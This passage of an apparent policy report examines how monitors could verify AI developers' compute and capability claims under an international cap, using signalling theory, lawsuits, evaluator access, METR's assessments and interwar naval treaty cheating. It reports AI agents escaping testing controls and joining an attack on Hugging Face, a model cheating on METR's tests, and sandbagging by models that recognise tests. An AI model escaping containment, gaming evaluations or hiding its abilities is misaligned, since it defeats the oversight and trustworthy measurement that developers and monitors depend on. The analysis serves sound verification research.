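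A simplified version shows why precise claims aren't credible. Suppose a training run used between 0 and 10 units of compute, with every amount equally likely. The monitor wants an accurate estimate, and the company wants the estimate to be one unit too low.

1. If the monitor believed exact figures, a company that used 8 units would report 7.
2. The monitor would expect this and add one unit to every report, so the company would report 6 instead.
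3. The monitor would adjust again, and exact figures would stop meaning anything.

Vaguer claims can still be believable. Suppose the company says only "low" for anything below 7 units and "high" for anything above. The monitor estimates 3.5 when it hears "low" and 8.5 when it hears "high", the middle of each range. A company that used 8 units would like the monitor to believe 7. It does better to say "high", because 8.5 is closer to 7 than 3.5 is. A company that used 6 units would like the monitor to believe 5, so it does better to say "low". The monitor can believe either claim because lying would move its estimate further from the one the company wants.

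The further the company's interests are from the monitor's, the less it can communicate. If it wanted the estimate to be at least 2.5 units too low, even "low" and "high" would be useless. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the listener does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. The preferences of a company near a cap are far from the monitor's, because it wants the monitor to decide that it complied whether or not it did, rather than just to make a slightly lower estimate. If making a false claim is no harder or riskier than making a true one, every company will say "we are below the cap" and the monitor will learn nothing.

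Real companies fall between the two theories, because they can lie but may be harmed by doing so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models speakers in this position. The harm might come from random audits, penalties or the effort of falsifying accounts. In the model, almost all speakers still exaggerate, though less as the harm from lying increases. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so they are not fooled on average.

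The discount penalizes honest speakers. If a monitor added 10% to every developer's compute figure to correct for assumed understatement, a developer that truthfully reported 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to have used 1.045 × 10^26 and broken a cap of 10^26. An honest company close to a limit therefore has a selfish reason to want outside verification. In Kartik's model, the speakers with the best news all make the same extreme claims, so the listener cannot tell them apart. Under a cap, these speakers would be the developers claiming to have used the least compute.

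### How far a claim should move the monitor

Bayes' rule turns these arguments into numbers. Let p be the chance of a violation before the monitor hears a claim, v the share of violators who would make the claim, and c the share of compliant companies who would make it. After hearing it,

chance of violation = (v × p) / (v × p + c × (1 − p))

Suppose 10% of companies violate a compute cap, and 95% of compliant companies and 90% of violators say they are below it. Among 1,000 companies, 855 compliant ones and 90 violators would make this claim, so about 9.5% of the companies making it would be violators. Hearing the claim would lower a monitor's estimate of the chance that a company is violating the cap from 10% to about 9.5%, which is too small a change to be of much use.

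The result depends on the ratio between v and c, so a claim is informative only if violators are much less or much more likely to make it than compliant companies are. Repeating the claim in ten interviews adds no evidence, because the company made a single decision to say it. An analyst who treated the interviews as independent evidence would wrongly lower the estimated chance of violation to about 6%.

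Silence is more informative here. The 55 companies that say nothing include 10 violators, so the chance that a silent company is a violator rises to about 18%. But this assumes that only 5% of compliant companies stay silent, which is far from current practice. In the index by Wan and colleagues, 11 of 13 developers gave no figure for the compute of their final training run, when no international cap existed. If 85% of compliant companies stayed silent, silence would raise the chance only from 10% to about 11.6%, even if every violator stayed silent too. If an agreement made disclosure normal, silence would be grounds for suspicion even before inspectors checked any figures.

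Some claims are riskier to make if they are false. Suppose a company gives the monitor its complete training logs, and that 80% of compliant companies would do this but only 5% of violators. If the monitor had put the chance of violation at 10%, it should now lower that to about 0.7%. Grossman describes a similar method for products whose quality is hard to verify, in which the seller offers a warranty against something everyone can observe, such as a breakdown. A developer could agree to pay a large sum if a later inspection found that it had exceeded the cap. This promise would be much more expensive for a company that had violated the cap than for one that had complied.

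OpenAI's loss figures, which Pachocki published despite the concern about competitors, are a less clear example. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for sharing them "at a real cost to itself" and said an X user called Tenobrus had confirmed that cost. An earlier version of his post credited the confirmation to METR, which would have been much stronger support. Still, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham took only two days to work out from the figures how sharply OpenAI's pretraining had accelerated, and a competitor could have done the same.

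But giving up an advantage to rivals does not show that OpenAI's figures are true. An invented curve would have misled those rivals, so OpenAI would have given up less by lying. The disclosure also helped OpenAI commercially because, as Raschka points out, it supported the view that pretraining is still improving, which investors would like to hear. The sacrifice is better evidence that OpenAI takes shared limits seriously than that its measurements are right.

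### Overclaims that American authorities have pursued

The best-documented false claims about AI are exaggerations aimed at customers and investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Together they paid $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

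In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged a company called Workado for advertising that its software was 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that the software was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general text, little better than chance. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. The same month, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had said AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

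These cases show that companies do invent AI capabilities when money depends on them, and that authorities can sometimes prove it. But the cases involved small companies whose products outsiders could test or whose staff knew that the technology did not exist. Larger developers have subtler methods, such as Meta's use of a specially tuned Llama 4 on a leaderboard. The cases were also all overclaims. Customers will complain to the FTC if a capability they paid for is missing, but they have no reason to complain if a product is better than advertised.

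### Reasons to understate or keep quiet

There is less evidence of deliberate understatement, partly for that reason, but companies have clear motives for it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish certain safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

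A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to leave small amounts of compute out of their reports. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could get below the 10^26 threshold by finding an excuse to omit a tenth of it. The motive is strongest for a company with only one model near the threshold, because a company that already has a frontier model remains covered whatever it says about the next one. The European Union's AI Act creates a similar incentive at 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. An analyst should look hardest at figures just below either threshold, and at which compute the developer counted.

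Competition gives companies a non-legal reason to withhold information. It was Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted material included pretraining losses, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published a loss curve within a month of METR's report. If Calvin was right, the company soon decided it could reveal something it had treated as too sensitive. A monitor should therefore ask for withheld figures again later, since they may become less commercially sensitive but still be useful for verification.

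SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. They must describe the redactions and their reasons as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A described redaction is more useful to a monitor than silence, because it shows that a specific fact exists and that the developer could later be made to produce it.

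### Reputation, leaks and legal liability

Critics of this suspicious approach have some reason to say that large companies rarely tell outright lies about technical facts, since customers would stop trusting them, employees would talk and authorities would sue. These pressures make a company more likely to omit a fact or choose a convenient definition than to invent a number, but they all depend on someone finding out.

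A company's concern for its reputation is a good check on its claims about capabilities that customers can use. If a developer exaggerates how well its model writes code, programmers will soon notice and complain. But few customers will ever learn how many tokens the developer used in training, so it can understate that number without losing their trust.

Leaks are a greater danger for a company that lies about compute. If 50 employees know the true figure and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. If the company lets only ten people see the figure, the chance falls below 10%. SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious dangers, but a government that supported the deception could classify the figure and prosecute anyone who revealed it.

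SB 53 already forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty is about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute, first through the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures or regulations with heavier penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check carefully that the figures are true. But they warn that executives might still deceive the public, or that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

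The most important test so far concerns OpenAI's statements about safety. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

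The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public record contained about a third of the incidents if both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, but the definitions may differ and no court has tested either number. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages, so even legal demands produced only part of the evidence.

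OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 in its response. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards. The company had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

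The possible penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Eighty violations would cost them $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but one violation for each of a million misled customers would cost $5 billion. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its attorney general alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If either state wins a large judgment, companies will have a stronger reason to be careful about what they say.

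That would help a foreign monitor only indirectly. Both states are acting for their own residents, and neither suit is about a training compute figure. A national government that wanted its companies to appear compliant would also have no reason to punish them for understating their compute. A monitor should therefore give legal liability more weight when someone other than that government, such as a state attorney general or a private investor, can sue.

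## Testing a claim independently

A lawsuit over a false claim can take years, and a monitor will usually need an answer sooner. It may get one if someone outside the company tests the model. What the tester can learn depends on their access, which can range from downloading a publicly available model to working in the company's office.

### Four levels of access

| Access | Who can test | Main cost | What a tester can repeat | What stays hidden |
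|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with enough chips | Hardware | Benchmarks, loss, parameter count | Training data and compute |
| Paid interface | Any customer the company accepts | A fee per token | Benchmarks on the finished product | The base model and any unannounced changes |
| Testing before release | Testers the company picks | Skilled staff working to a deadline | Benchmarks, sometimes with safeguards off | Most earlier versions and internal models |
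| Work inside the company | Evaluators the company admits | Months of staff time | Calculations from internal records | Whatever the company declines to show |

Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because nobody needs the developer's permission. Rival states can each compute a digital fingerprint of the file, confirm that they have the same model and run the same test. Hardware can be an obstacle. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. A tester would need two servers, which would cost $32 an hour to rent at $2 per chip.

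Most leading American models are available only through a paid interface that sends the tester's questions to the company's servers. Running 500 tasks that use a million tokens each would cost $5,000 at $10 per million tokens. But the company can turn customers away, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so it would be harder for a Chinese monitor to test Claude than for an American monitor to test DeepSeek.

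Before a release, the company decides who may test the model and for how long. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and several private testers, and that assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Testers may also get access that customers do not have. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without the usual guardrails and could read the model's raw chain of thought.

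Even so, this kind of testing comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests could also miss a breach of a capability ceiling for months, because a company might breach it on the day its staff began using a model, long before anyone outside could try it.

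Each extra level of access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A monitor with access to several countries' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

### Why a test sets only a minimum

A test can establish only a minimum for what a model can do. Suppose an agreement sets a ceiling of 50% on a programming benchmark, and a company says its model scores 40%. If a tester gets the model to solve 55% of a large set of new problems, the company has broken the limit. If the tester also gets 40%, the company may still have broken it, because someone with better prompts, more attempts or a larger thinking budget might get 60%.

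Overclaims are therefore easier to expose than underclaims. If a company claims a score of 70% and publishes its method, a tester who follows that method and gets 45% has good grounds to ask for an explanation. The company will want to help, since it wants people to believe the higher figure. A company that claims 40% has no such motive, and repeating its method will confirm the 40% even if a better method would have produced a higher score. To check a low claim, the tester has to try harder than the developer did to get a high score.

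In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network ten times, and the model completed the whole attack three times. At that success rate, a tester who made only three attempts would have about a one in three chance of seeing them all fail. METR had relatively little time to test o3 in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

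Testers can narrow the gap by training the model further on the relevant kind of task. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could make it do. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure. A monitor without that infrastructure would have to accept the company's own estimate, even though the company has the least interest in a high result.

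An agreement could add a margin to a model's first test result, which can understate what the model will later achieve. If experience showed that users typically raised a model's score by ten percentage points in the year after its release, the parties could treat a first result of 40% as reaching a 50% limit. This margin would penalise developers that test their models thoroughly, so they would need a way to qualify for a smaller one.

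### When models outgrow the tests

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the rules of the task to get a better score.

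| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

If an agreement had set a ceiling of 40 hours, the model would have complied under the first rule and exceeded it under the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of others. That conclusion is reasonable, but a monitor should not count it as fully independent of OpenAI's claims.

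By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) had also concluded from tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Cost is one likely reason, because establishing that a task takes a skilled person 200 hours requires paying skilled people to do it. Having three people do each of 20 such tasks would take 12,000 hours, or $1.2 million at $100 an hour, and the next generation of models might soon solve them all. The test would then show only that the models could do at least the hardest task in it, which is little help in deciding whether they were above a higher ceiling.

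### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests a rival country's models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, in areas such as cybersecurity, programming, science and mathematics. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not have changed the models during the test.

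CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the programming and cybersecurity tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software, its scores were well below the developers' own:

| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
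| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 73% | 67% | 6 points |

GPT-5's score fell slightly more than DeepSeek's, which suggests that CAISI's set-up was generally harder or less well suited to the models than the developers' own. The first row alone is therefore not good evidence that DeepSeek exaggerated. A monitor should put several companies' models through the same procedure before treating one company's shortfall as suspicious.

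In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China when it was released, but still behind the leading American ones. Moonshot had advertised that the model, using tools such as web search, scored higher than GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. CAISI's judgment and Moonshot's claim can both be true, because a model that leads on one test may trail on most others.

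The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro differed more clearly from the developer's claim. CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's technical report had suggested a gap of three to six months. At Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight months is about 11 points and three to six months is about four to eight. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, which makes them harder to train for and may explain part of the difference, but it also means DeepSeek cannot repeat them.

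China could object that CAISI belongs to the government of its main rival. The Commerce Department presented the 2025 results as proof of American superiority, and CAISI also scored how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which doesn't measure capability. A low score for DeepSeek suited the American government in 2025, but under a capability ceiling a high score might suit it better, because it would put China in breach.

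The best answer to the objection is that China, or a neutral country, can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, so CAISI's results on those tests deserve more trust than its results on private ones, whatever its motives. Nobody can check a closed American model this way. If the United States and China accepted a ceiling now, China's open-weight developers would be much easier to check than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Chinese negotiators could fairly ask for something in return.

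### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the closest outside examination of a company's own progress, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, which no test of a finished product could measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied its internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

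*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR checked Anthropic's records and reasoning, so it would probably have missed a well-constructed set of false scores. However, its staff could ask the researchers who produced the numbers to explain them.

METR compared Anthropic's recent rate of improvement with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

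| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

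METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Someone monitoring only training compute would therefore have seen nothing unusual. Evidence from released models was also incomplete. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

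The estimates are too uncertain to enforce a precise limit on the rate of progress. If an agreement had prohibited progress at more than 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would have been in breach according to METR's main analysis, but not according to the analysis with other developers' models. METR suggested that the second figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

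Anthropic mostly redacted the most informative evidence, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's commercial reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. METR (2025) was more satisfied the year before, when it read both versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance.

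Despite the redactions, the access revealed information that a foreign monitor could not have found alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version allowed that the overall figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was true of that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

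In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed very little risk of automating research, but judged the published evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Outsiders who had only the survey summary could not have caught that mistake.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This should worry a monitor more than the redactions, because a company that volunteers for an inspection can also narrow it, and verifying a limit on the compute used to improve models would require this kind of evidence. METR was at least able to tell the public that Anthropic had dropped this part of the work.

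### Embedded evaluators

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

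OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower pilots, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
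| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot with its own staff. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomed the choice of assessors. For a treaty monitor, the narrow scope matters more than the short duration, because none of the four pilots is meant to check a compute figure or a benchmark score.

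Evaluators get their money in different ways. METR accepted free tokens but no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That independence is hard to achieve because evaluators of closed models cannot work without the companies' permission.

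Companies can also restrict what testers publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that testers needed its written approval to publish and had to treat anything an unreleased model produced as confidential. METR said that OpenAI had used this power only to protect confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusions as a result. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information, and that the public should not mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

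The new terms are better. Apollo Research says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude. It cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If the refusal concerns a specific point, a foreign monitor could use it to decide what to ask about next. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, but a monitor checking compliance with a limit might learn of a breach only after the company had ended it.

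*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that a member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

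The argument about authority is convincing, and METR concedes part of it by noting that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. The argument about closeness is weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since publicly said that Anthropic understated its acceleration. Another government would still have little reason to trust an evaluator chosen by its rival's company. It might accept a team picked by both sides, with the same right to describe what it was not allowed to see. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, but an American law would not by itself put a Chinese monitor on the team.

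### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A test result applies only to the model tested. If the tester has downloaded the weights, a digital fingerprint can confirm which model they belong to. If the company runs the model, the tester sees only a name and answers, and the company can put a different model behind that name between the test and ordinary use. It may have an innocent reason, such as using a version that costs less to run during busy periods.

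The same uncertainty can affect open-weight models when other companies host them. In 2025 Moonshot AI found that some hosts of its Kimi K2 model got noticeably worse results than its own service, and it released software for customers to compare hosts. A monitor that tested a badly hosted copy would underestimate the model's capabilities.

Repeating a test later can reveal a large change in a model's ability, but detecting a small one takes many more questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly one month and 50% the next. If its ability hadn't changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Detecting a three-point change with similar confidence would take about 2,000 questions, at ten times the cost.

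Evaluators inside the company could do better by recording the fingerprint of the model they tested and comparing it, at times they choose, with that of the model on the company's servers. They would also need a list of the company's other models, because a match for one model would not rule out a stronger one that the company hadn't mentioned.

### Whether the model is performing at full strength

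A model can score low for several reasons besides low ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises testers to check whether the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and OpenAI uses the word for a model that hides its abilities when it detects a test. A model may sandbag without its developer intending it, but if an agreement capped capabilities, the developer would benefit from the sandbagging and have little reason to look for it.

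The problem is becoming more likely because models increasingly recognise tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. The model also misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A monitor should be similarly wary of a model that scores just below a ceiling after its predecessors had improved steadily.

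To check whether a score understates a model's capability, testers can read the model's reasoning, if the company allows it. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score rises more than so little training should explain, and compare the score with evidence from outside the tests. If a model's training compute and pretraining loss suggest a capability of about 157 but it scores 145, the monitor should ask why before accepting the lower number.

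A monitor can also compare its test result with what customers use the model to do, because a company cannot sell an ability that its model never shows. If customers routinely pay for the model to finish work that it failed in the monitor's test, the test result is too low. This comparison does not work for a model that only the company's own staff can use. Somebody would have to be inside the company to see what work such a model does.

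## What arms control declarations show

Monitors of earlier agreements seldom had anyone inside the organisations they were checking, so they compared declarations and boasts with whatever evidence they could find elsewhere. States have made such comparisons for about a century, and in several cases confessions or captured documents later showed who had been lying, but no similar record exists yet for AI.

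The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Baker and colleagues note that it examines states' declarations for both correctness and completeness. A declaration is incorrect if a listed item has the wrong weight or purpose, and incomplete if an item is missing. Most of the successes below began with an incorrect figure, and missing items usually took longer to find.

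### Warships heavier than their declared weight

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited the size of their warships. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons and cruisers at 10,000, and required the parties to tell one another the weight and dimensions of each new ship. Tonnage under the treaties meant standard displacement, which the 1930 London treaty defines as a ship's weight when ready for sea with its crew, guns and stores, but without fuel or spare boiler water (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

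Germany accepted similar rules in agreements with Britain. The 1937 agreement required each side to give the other full details of its building programme at least four months in advance, according to the Nuremberg trial record published by the history site PHDN.

Japan declared its Mogami class of cruisers at 8,500 tons each. It also had a limit on its total cruiser tonnage, so a low figure for each ship left room for more of them. Germany declared the battleships Bismarck and Tirpitz at 35,000 tons, exactly the maximum. American intelligence had quite different figures by 1942, as the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) and the same office's *Tirpitz* (1942) show:

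| Ship | Declared weight | American figure, 1942 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami | 8,500 tons | 14,000 tons | 65% |
| Tirpitz | 35,000 tons | 41,500 tons | 19% |

The Mogami comparison exaggerates the original lie, because Japan had since given the ship heavier guns, and the 14,000-ton figure was an estimate. The figure for Tirpitz is more reliable because the Nuremberg record also gives a 20% understatement for German capital ships.

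Foreign navies had attachés, photographs and occasional sightings, but a 20% excess in weight was hard to detect. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so an analyst can estimate its weight from the size of the hull below the waterline. Tirpitz was 792 feet long at the waterline and 118 feet wide. If the underwater hull filled 55% of a box of that length and width, it displaced about 1,470 tons for every foot of draught (the depth of the hull below the water). An observer who misjudged the draught by three feet would misjudge the weight by about 4,400 tons, two-thirds of Tirpitz's excess over the limit. The observer would also have to guess how much fuel was on board.

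A much larger falsehood would have been obvious. According to the Nuremberg transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, the German naval commander Erich Raeder was asked about two ships that had begun as 10,000-ton designs. He agreed that any naval expert who saw them would know that they had grown to 26,000 tons.

The British Admiralty made most of the comparisons, and it often accepted the German figures. Bismarck's wide, shallow hull seemed to suit the Baltic, where Germany would face the Soviet fleet. A popular history on the site Weapons and Warfare argues that the British refused to believe the ship was meant for the open ocean. The title of Maiolo's *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996), a study of Admiralty technical intelligence, suggests that some people in Britain were less trusting. But the Admiralty could not prove cheating, and an accusation might have ended an agreement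 that Britain wanted to keep.

Britain could ask for explanations, but it had no right to board a ship and measure it. In 1936 it asked Japan's naval attaché for the technical details behind Japan's figures for the old destroyers and submarines that Japan intended to keep, as the American ambassador reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*. The overweight ships entered service without penalty, and Hitler renounced the naval agreement with Britain in April 1939.

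A compute cap is much like a tonnage limit. Both restrict one physical quantity that depends mostly on things outsiders cannot see, and both encourage the parties to build up to the limit. Every navy that wanted the largest legal battleship would declare 35,000 tons whether or not that was true, so Britain learned almost nothing from the number. A developer's claim to be just below a compute cap would be equally uninformative.

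Someone monitoring an AI agreement would be in a worse position than the Admiralty was. Epoch AI's most confident estimates of training compute may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so a monitor could not use them to detect a 20% excess.

### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union had the opposite reason to mislead. It tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev spent the next few years exaggerating how many it could build. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. No treaty required him to publish a number. He wanted the United States to think an attack would be too dangerous, and exaggerating cost much less than building the missiles.

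American analysts at first had little evidence to contradict Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles. In December 1957 they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. U-2 spy planes found no large force, but they had photographed only part of the country before the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap".

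The evidence improved in August 1960, when the first successful Corona satellite mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. The first Soviet missiles were so large that they had to travel by rail, which meant analysts could search for launch sites along the railways. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers that could attack the United States, and the missile gap turned out to be in America's favour.

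Coverage mattered because the analysts were trying to show that something did not exist. Suppose satellites have photographed half of the places where launchers might be. If there are ten launch sites, scattered at random, the chance of missing all of them is about one in a thousand. If there is only one, the chance is one in two. The same photographs could therefore almost rule out a large missile force but not a small one.

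In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. This publicly undermined Khrushchev's claims, but the United States still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of a missile gap had helped make a large build-up popular, though it was not the only reason for the build-up.

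An AI company that exaggerates its model's abilities could do similar harm by persuading a rival government to lift its own limits. The monitor should not assume that an overclaim is harmless just because the model complies with the agreement. It should also ask who on its own side wants the claim to be true. For example, the US Air Force, which was seeking more missiles, continued to favour high estimates of the Soviet force.

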